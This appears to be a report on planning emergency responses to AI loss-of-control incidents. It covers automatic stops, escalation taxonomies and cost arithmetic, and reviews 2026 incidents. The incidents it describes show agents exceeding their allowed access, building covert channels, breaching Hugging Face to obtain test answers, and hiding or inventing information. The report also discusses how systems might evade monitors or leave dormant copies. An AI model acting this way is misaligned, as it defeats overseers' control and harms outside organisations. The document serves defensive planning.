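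The automatic version was therefore about three times as fast, although the two medians cover different sets of attacks. It contained roughly half as many attacks, partly because the model dismissed some of them. An operator could avoid much of that drop by letting the model stop activity but not close alerts, though human reviewers would then have more work. A response time of 8.9 minutes is still too slow for some failures. In the example where damage doubles every minute, the loss would reach about $4.8 million rather than $20,000.

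Two of the 16 automatic actions each day hit something harmless, such as an engineer who was isolated during an incident. Requiring 95% confidence still left 1.3 mistaken actions out of 14 a day. At $50,000 each, two false alarms a day would cost $36.5 million a year, and the stop would be worthwhile only if the chance of the $200 million loss were above 18%. But locking out one engineer for an hour costs much less than halting a product. The researchers concluded that automatic response suits a narrow set of actions with high confidence and limited side effects.

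Operators can often reduce the cost of each false alarm more easily than the number of false alarms. If the stop first pauses the agent for ten minutes while somebody checks, and each wrongful pause costs $2,000, then 20 a year cost $40,000 and the threshold for p falls from 0.5% to 0.02%. The agent must stay off if nobody answers.

Frequent false alarms also affect how staff behave. If a real failure has a 0.5% chance each year and the trigger misfires 20 times a year, staff will see about 4,000 false alarms for every real one. They will sensibly expect the next alarm to be false, and some will restart the system without checking it. The operator therefore needs a rule about what staff must check before a restart, and the check must be easy enough that they will do it.

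### Gruetzemacher's taxonomy

So far, the choice of whether people or machines should respond has depended on speed, but Gruetzemacher bases it mainly on what has gone wrong. He considers catastrophic loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. He divides the extremely costly cases into accidents and those caused by adversaries, meaning AI systems that intentionally undermine human control.

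| Situation | Recommended approach | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental, control recoverable | Automatic stops, which he calls circuit breakers | Cut the links between systems, investigate, then reset quickly |
| Adversarial, control recoverable | Graduated escalation | Take increasingly severe steps, each with higher authority, and keep them until somebody verifies that the threat is contained |
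| Control impossible to regain | Resilience | Change infrastructure beforehand so that the situation can't arise or becomes recoverable |

Automatic stops suit accidents because the failure usually ends when the systems stop reacting to one another. Stock exchanges halt trading in a rapid fall for the same reason, and nuclear reactors shut down when a measurement leaves its safe range. An adversary adapts, so a stop that resets quickly might only let it try again. Escalation is based partly on Cold War plans for nuclear crises and requires people with the authority to accept heavy damage.

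Gruetzemacher classifies responses by how much infrastructure they affect. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre. Class 1 might shut down several, or part of a network. Class 2 turns off critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could endanger people who depend on medical equipment and disrupt food supplies. He suggests moving up a class roughly when the incident's damage equals what the higher-class response would cause. He considers automatic stops generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be catastrophic.

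A response playbook has no value when control can't be regained, so D is zero, but money spent beforehand may still help. One of his examples is a robot that works only while it keeps receiving cryptographic authorisation from equipment under human control, with the check built into its hardware. Another is a physical switch for power stations that nobody can bypass over a network. He also wants countries to stockpile food and medical supplies for a shutdown, so that leaders would dare to order one. On a smaller scale, a fallback service makes a shutdown easier for a company to order.

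Dividing incidents by intent works less well when they unfold very slowly or very quickly. Gruetzemacher classes the loss of human skills and oversight over many years as accidental, but a circuit breaker can't do much about a process with no sudden change to trigger it. He also describes a short, urgent period in which a capable system has escaped but hasn't yet spread or made backup copies. Under his taxonomy, this is adversarial and the response is deliberate escalation, but the period may end before anyone has authorised the first step. He allows automatic stops against adversaries in certain extreme circumstances, such as when people can no longer carry out containment properly. Planners would do better to use them whenever irreversible harm would occur before people could respond, whether the failure is accidental or adversarial.

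### An accident that looks like an attack

Gruetzemacher describes accidents that look like adversarial behaviour because several AI systems unintentionally reinforce one another. A hypothetical example shows how this could affect a response.

A delivery company runs hundreds of agents. On a Sunday, an engineer sees one of them booking the same lorries over and over, and she pauses it. Two minutes later it is running again. She revokes its access token, and it gets a new one. Then the logs she was reading disappear. The system appears to be resisting shutdown and hiding the evidence.

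One agent restarts any job that ends unexpectedly, another replaces expired tokens, and a third deletes old logs when the disk is full, as it is now because of the flood of bookings. All three are doing what somebody asked. If the engineer treats the agent as an adversary, she will isolate one machine, check whether that worked, and ask her manager for permission to cut off part of the network, while the bookings continue. An automatic stop that cut every agent off from the booking system once bookings reached ten times their usual rate would have ended the flood within a minute.

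The opposite mistake, treating an agent's deliberate attempt to keep running as an accident, can be worse because the team may reset the stop after an hour. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system might leave dormant copies that restart when containment relaxes.

He acknowledges that his framework doesn't explain how to tell whether agents are adversarial when staff first detect an incident. But stopping them is right in either case, and the difference matters only when somebody wants to restart them. Suppose keeping the agents off for a three-day investigation costs $300,000, and restarting them too early would cost $20 million if they are adversarial. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that they are adversarial is above 1.5%. The playbook can therefore have agents stopped quickly and automatically, then give people time to decide when to restart them. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing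 systems back in a restricted "safe mode" until staff have verified that the threat is gone, which would also reduce the cost of waiting.

### A system that anticipates the stop

A capable AI system may be able to get around a fixed response. If it can learn what triggers the response, it may avoid the trigger, interfere with the monitor, or act in a way the response doesn't affect. Gruetzemacher expects the most dangerous systems to prepare countermeasures. A rule simple enough to run in seconds may also be easy to predict. Somani and colleagues ask developers for containment that is both rapid and flexible, but a simple fixed rule isn't flexible.

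A predictable stop still handles accidents and agents that exceed their limits without planning around the controls. Knight Capital's trading software, for example, could not have planned around a limit on its positions. An operator that built no stop because a hypothetical future system might evade it would be exposed to these much more ordinary failures.

Operators can also make the stop depend on things that the AI system can't change, even if it knows about them. Ghanem argues that somebody must be able to halt the system without relying on the models and tools it shares with its own checks, because an attacker who compromises those may disable every check that uses them. A simple separate program can trigger this halt, as long as a person remains responsible for its settings. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US agencies advise operators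 to build their controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. The agencies also recommend having people and AI systems try to defeat the controls before anyone relies on them, but using AI systems for this only where a mistake couldn't harm critical systems.

An agent that stays below the trigger also has to work more slowly. If a limit stops any agent that does more than $10,000 of damage a minute, an agent just under it needs about a week to cause $100 million. A team that responds in 50 minutes would hold the loss to about $500,000, so the human playbook becomes valuable again. This works only if the limit measures the damage itself, or something closely tied to it, and covers all copies of the agent together. Somebody must also notice the damage without an alarm.

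Gruetzemacher hopes that credible containment would deter an adversarial system from trying to take control. It might if the system weighed its chances and had good reason to wait. But he also notes that a system that expects to be replaced soon may take significant risks, and nobody knows how a real one would choose. Planners should give deterrence no weight in D until there is some evidence that it works.

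## What exercises and the incidents of 2026 show

Developers publish little about the emergencies they rehearse, so outsiders must rely on news reports, company policies and survey answers. The incidents of 2026 are a harder test of the four criteria, because planners can ask whether the criteria would have led a developer to prepare for each incident, given only what people knew beforehand.

### What developers are known to rehearse

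Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They think it will most likely be a cyberattack that cuts people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin when a swarm of agents escapes from an internal test, or when somebody finds a harmful use for a model already available. Many industry insiders told Curi they expect a major event within six to twelve months.

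A company would need a different playbook for each of those beginnings, because in the first it has to stop its own agents and in the second it has to restrict a product that customers depend on. But the planning Curi describes is mainly political. The executives expect Democrats to try to shut AI down after such an event, and they want to educate members of Congress and influence the laws that follow. Doing this well would not ensure that a company has an engineer who can stop the swarm.

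Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI told Curi that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that it does not regard these scenarios as inevitable. This confirms that OpenAI holds exercises, but it does not show which scenarios the company chooses, how often it rehearses them, or whether anyone has to operate a real control.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan that staff use to decide whether an event is an incident, how severe it is and whom to notify. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for all of them except manipulation, for which its methods are at an early stage. These estimates are close to the first two criteria for choosing playbooks. The framework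 does not explain how OpenAI weighs planning cost or existing coverage, and it lists no playbooks.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for public plans to control misaligned models at eight companies. It found none at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and an early sketch without technical details at Google DeepMind. The Chinese developer Z.ai had not published a plan either, but it told the institute that it had a formal emergency response plan with a trigger threshold, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. It also said it had run at least one full live drill in the previous twelve months and could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours.

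Someone who had read only Z.ai's public documents might have concluded that it had no plan. OpenAI's incident response plan is also unpublished, so outsiders can't tell from "no public plan found" whether a company has one. The institute was also searching for control plans, which a company could lack even if it drilled for emergencies every month. Survey answers aren't proof of preparation either. Z.ai described its own drill, and the institute's summary does not mention any independent check.

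Developers have good reason to keep parts of a playbook secret, since an attacker could use its triggers and contact details. But they could safely publish the date of the last drill, the family of scenarios it covered, and whether the team stopped the system in time. Outsiders would learn much more from those three facts than from a general assurance that exercises take place.

### Exercises with governments

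Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a tabletop exercise that CISA's partnership with industry held in June 2024. Participants said that a cyberattack on a system that uses AI would require a different playbook from a typical hack. In January 2025, CISA published an AI playbook that sets out how companies and government should share information about attacks on AI systems. The exercise helped prepare them for such attacks, but in 2026 AI systems were carrying out attacks themselves. In May of that year, Gruetzemacher wrote that very little work still addressed what to do once an AI system was operating outside human control.

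Other exercises have covered situations further from everyday operations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a crisis simulation. Afterward, one attendee, Peter Huang, said that no plan or manual existed for any of the contingencies and that it seemed impossible to write one that would cover them all, though he valued the workshop as a starting point. RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers a series of exercises about the day after artificial general intelligence arrives, including a "robot insurgency".

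Such exercises can help officials practise decisions they would otherwise face for the first time in a crisis. But in the incidents that came to light in 2026, agents reached computers they were not supposed to reach during training and tests, often without anyone noticing, and none of this resembled an insurgency.

### Four cases and their dates

The Hugging Face case has the best-documented dates. They come from OpenAI's technical report and from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which reconstructs events from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. Anthropic's disclosure dates come from Anadolu Agency (July 2026) and Reuters (September 2026). The evidence for the other two cases is thinner. Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026), a repost on a political website, is the source for the contractor's warning in the Google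 case. "Not stated" in the table means none of these accounts gives a date.

| | OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's test breaches | OpenAI agents and Australia's Medicare | Google's Gemini test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | First misuse of an internal system on 8 May; attack on Hugging Face from 11 July | April (a fourth breach dates from January) | June | May |
| Detection | Outage on 4 July; OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July | By 30 July, in a search of old transcripts (August for the fourth) | Not stated | Contractor's warning in late July; Google's confirmation about four months after the test |
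| Containment | Partial on 4 July; renewed on 20 July | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Notice to those affected | By 21 July | Not stated | 84 days after the access | Not stated |
| Public disclosure | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 30 July (September for the fourth) | By October | By about mid-September |

The Hugging Face case began with agents that could not complete their tasks. In May, one of them found it could leave files in an internal store of software packages, and others began using the store as a message board. Some later found ways to reach the internet through it. On 4 July their activity overloaded the store and caused an outage. OpenAI withdrew the compromised credentials, deleted the messages and repaired the flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents then rebuilt the message board, and a second unknown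 flaw let them out a few days later.

OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym, which they expected to find at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. They carried out about 17,600 actions over several days, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. The only customer content they accessed was the test's solutions, in five datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI learned it was responsible only when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

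The Medicare case is harder to assess. The Western Journal's *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'*, a partisan outlet's summary of other reporting, says OpenAI models reached government records in the Medicare database and tried to enter the systems of at least three other agencies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions only the hacking of an Australian government website. Planners should not assume from these accounts that the models took patients' records.

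Freedom Bunker attributes the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to tests run with one contractor, Irregular. The models' instructions reportedly described these tests as simulations, but the models could reach the real internet. This explanation may be right for some of the incidents, but it can't fully explain the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI says its agents escaped from an internal environment through an unknown flaw.

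### Which criterion would have selected them?

Planners can easily find an old warning for almost any disaster. To make the test fair, they should use only documents that existed before each incident and count only warnings that were specific enough to prepare for. "AI might escape human control" is too vague for an engineer to act on.

By July 2026, OpenAI had come fairly close to naming the Hugging Face scenario. Its May framework included models that evade their developer's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be theft if a human did it. A year earlier, an appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, had suggested safeguards for models used inside the company, including an AI monitor that watches agents' actions, human approval of those actions, and logs that agents cannot edit.

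Checking what existing procedures covered would have been a better guide than estimating the probability of a swarm of agents attacking Hugging Face, which nobody could have done reliably. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails it uses in its products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had turned certain safeguards off for these tests to measure the models' full abilities. A planner who checked in May whether each existing procedure worked during internal tests could have found this gap without predicting what would happen in July. The missing step was an alert that reached somebody with the authority to stop all the agents involved.

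The outage on 4 July greatly strengthened the case for preparation. It was already a control incident under the definition US agencies published in October, because agents had compromised their operator's own system. For Hugging Face, it was a near miss. OpenAI repaired the flaw the agents had used but did not stop them from looking for another. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

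IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. Both accounts can be true. Making models that don't seek forbidden shortcuts is an unsolved research problem, but a company can quickly decide that agents stay paused after they break into an internal system.

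The documents relevant to Anthropic's breaches date from before January 2026. In the policy that the Future of Life Institute examined in 2025, Anthropic promised that once AI could fully automate junior researchers' work, it would explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals. A model needed far less capability than that to attack the wrong server during a security test. Apollo's 2025 advice to review what a system can reach would have been more useful, because an agent with a hacking task and an open internet connection is an obvious concern. The gap was again in coverage. The missing steps were to check the connection before each test and to search the transcripts promptly afterwards.

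Google DeepMind's threshold had a similar problem. In its 2025 framework, the company proposed to monitor a model's written reasoning once the model had a basic ability to undermine human control. But a model that believes it is attacking a simulation may break into a real company without trying to undermine human control. A planner could have found this mismatch by working through one ordinary security test. If Freedom Bunker's account of the contractor is right, Google also lacked a quick way to identify the affected companies from a contractor's warning.

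In May, a planner could reasonably have listed "an agent enters an outside organisation's system" and asked how the organisation would find out, although it would be hindsight to say OpenAI should have listed an attack on Medicare. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, indicated in public testimony that Australian officials would probably never have known if the company had not told them. When the victim can't discover an incident alone, the developer's preparation matters more, so D is high. The missing step was a regular search for outside systems that agents had entered, with a deadline for telling the systems' owners.

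Coverage would have done most of the work in three of the four cases, and D in the fourth. Likelihood would have helped least, but planners did not need to predict these events. In the earlier example of a test agent that reaches an outside system, D was $10 million, coverage 30% and the yearly cost $300,000. The playbook was worth having if the probability was above

0.3 ÷ (10 × 0.7) ≈ 4.3%

A planner who thought such an incident unlikely but not absurd, at 10%, would have prepared for it.

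This test has a serious weakness because it starts from incidents that happened. The same criteria would also have selected scenarios that did not occur, and nobody has counted the playbooks that went unused. The four cases also resemble one another, partly because developers searched for break-ins after the first one became public. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months, and in some of them models hid information from users or made it up, according to the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny (*OpenAI se snaží mírnit obavy z umělé inteligence*). A playbook for stopping agents that break into servers would not have helped much with hidden or made-up information.

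### Fast actions and slow discovery

If the agents' 17,600 actions against Hugging Face were spread evenly over the three days from 11 to 13 July, they made about four a minute. During a 50-minute response, they would have made about 200 more. But the longer delays in 2026 came before anyone started to respond. OpenAI's agents first misused the package store 57 days before the outage and 64 days before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic took at least six months to find its January breach. Eighty-four days passed between the Medicare access and OpenAI's notice to the Australian government.

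Those 84 days may include the time OpenAI took to notice the access, to work out what had happened, and to decide to tell Australia. Better monitoring shortens the first stage, good logs shorten the second, and a deadline shortens the third. Freedom Bunker reports that the contractor warned four laboratories in late July and that the laboratories disclosed one at a time over seven weeks. If so, some of the public delay came after the companies had been told. A developer may need weeks to establish the facts, but it can send a preliminary warning within a day so that the recipient can start saving its logs.

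In an invented example that compares speed with discovery, an agent spends two days inside another organisation's system and does $50,000 of damage a day. After it leaves, the passwords it exposed cost $5,000 a day until somebody warns the organisation 84 days later. The total loss is $100,000 + $420,000 = $520,000. The developer could buy an automatic stop that prevents 80% of such breaches, or a weekly search of its logs that leads to a warning seven days after the agent leaves.

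| Preparation | Average loss per attempted breach |
|---|---|
| None | $520,000 |
| Weekly search and warning | $135,000 |
| Automatic stop | $104,000 |
| Both | $27,000 |

The stop is better than the search only if it catches more than 74% of breaches. A new monitor may well miss more than a quarter of them, especially if nobody has yet seen the behaviour it is meant to detect. The search also shows which breaches the stop missed, so the developer can improve the stop.

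If the agent did $10 million of damage in its first hour, the search would still save only $385,000, and the developer should buy the stop instead. Planners can therefore compare the damage done in the first hours with the damage that accumulates before discovery. In the known 2026 cases, slow discovery deserves more weight, because the agents' direct damage seems to have been limited and outsiders went weeks or months without a warning. These cases may not be typical. An incident that shuts down a bank is hard to overlook, and one that a monitor stops within a minute may never become public, so the cases people study are likely to be those with long delays.

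A company that times its drills from the first alert rather than from the start of the failure could report a five-minute response to an agent that had been active since spring.

### What developers changed

OpenAI has published the most about its changes. By September, it required responders to pause suspicious activity unless they could identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The engineer on call no longer needs proof before stopping an agent, which removes one of the hardest decisions she faces. Anthropic was concentrating on whether AI monitors can detect sabotage at all, rather than on automatic shutdown. That order is sensible if the monitors are still unreliable, but an agent that is detected and not stopped can do as much damage as one that is never detected.

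OpenAI then extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and every evaluation involving a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported in October. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

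The replay is encouraging but weak evidence, since OpenAI's staff already knew what the incident looked like when they improved the monitoring. It also seems to start from the July escape, although according to Willison's timeline, agents had gained indirect internet access as early as 26 May. A new incident in September is a better test. An agent reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

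In November, it introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job has its own identity number, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing more output. Once somebody orders a stop, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests, which halts research instead of leaving agents unsupervised. The control is separate from the code researchers write for each job, because that code changes often and might break it.

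With the September detection time, the 30-minute rule and the 35-second stop, OpenAI might take about 46 minutes to halt an agent. It has since removed the human step for one kind of failure. Work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, under measures OpenAI described on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If detection still took 15 minutes, the total would fall to about 16. Nearly all of that is detection, so a faster stop would hardly help. Stopping the model's output also doesn't undo anything it has already set running on somebody else's computer.

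OpenAI has also changed how it discloses incidents. In September it admitted that it had reported incidents less systematically and less often than it should have, and said it would now publish them even when it was unsure of their significance. Its August technical report includes plans to centralise and strengthen incident response. These changes address the delays in the 2026 cases, but there is little evidence so far of how quickly OpenAI will warn the next victim.

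Outsiders will soon be able to check some of this work. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. This amounts to an independent estimate of part of the company's coverage. None of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, tests whether staff can carry out an emergency response.

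The assessors' access is also limited. In the blog commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. No court has yet examined that allegation.

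### When to reopen the list

OpenAI's May framework calls for an assessment at least every 12 months, and the company also considers new capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. But the agents misused the package store for 64 days before they attacked Hugging Face, so a yearly review on a random date had an 18% chance (64 ÷ 365) of falling in that period. Reviews every six months would have raised the chance to 35%. A review during those 64 days could have helped only if the reviewers knew about the message board.

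Planners should therefore reopen the list when certain events occur, and keep the calendar review for whatever those events miss.

| Event | What to estimate again | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| New model, tool or permission | Likelihood, and time to irreversible harm | What can the agent do now that it couldn't do before? |
| Near miss or incident | Likelihood and coverage | What stopped it, and would that work again? |
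| Failed drill | Coverage and D | Which other playbooks depend on the step that failed? |
| Changed procedure, supplier or staff | Coverage and planning cost | Do the playbook's controls and contacts still work? |
| Incident at another company | Likelihood and coverage | Do our agents have the same access? |

Two of these events preceded the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI began training an unusually persistent new model on 11 June, 30 days before the attack, and the outage came seven days before it. If OpenAI had given its planners a month to review the list after each event, they might have finished the first review on the day of the attack and the second three weeks later. After a serious near miss, the affected agents should stay paused until the review is finished, and a new model should be given the old one's permissions only after the review its arrival prompts.

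OpenAI has moved towards this. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Control Room now requires an approved safety case, an evidence-based argument that the work is safe, for every research job in which agents act. A developer could add the response playbook to that approval, so that after a major change nobody could start a job without confirming that staff can still stop it.

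New models and incidents can also show that the categories behind the list are out of date. In August, after the Hugging Face breach and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said the breach was not the only reason.

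Incidents at other companies are a developer's easiest source of warnings. One developer, apparently OpenAI, confirmed in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it uses other organisations' incident reports to identify risks. A developer that read about the Hugging Face incident in July could have searched its own transcripts for similar behaviour the same week.

After each event, planners need to review only the families of scenarios it affects, and often only one number. Reopening the whole list every time would soon exhaust them. Suppose that in a drill, pausing a group of agents takes 40 minutes instead of 5. In the earlier example, where damage starts at $10,000 and doubles every 10 minutes, the total response time rises from 50 minutes to 85, and the loss from $320,000 to about $3.6 million. Every playbook that uses the same control has the same problem,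 so the team should repair the control first and then repeat the drill.

Researchers know when a new model arrives, security staff see near misses, and the purchasing department knows when a supplier changes, but they may not know that a list of scenarios exists. The company should name one person who owns the list, tell the other departments to notify her of these events, and give her the authority to keep an agent paused until she has checked it.
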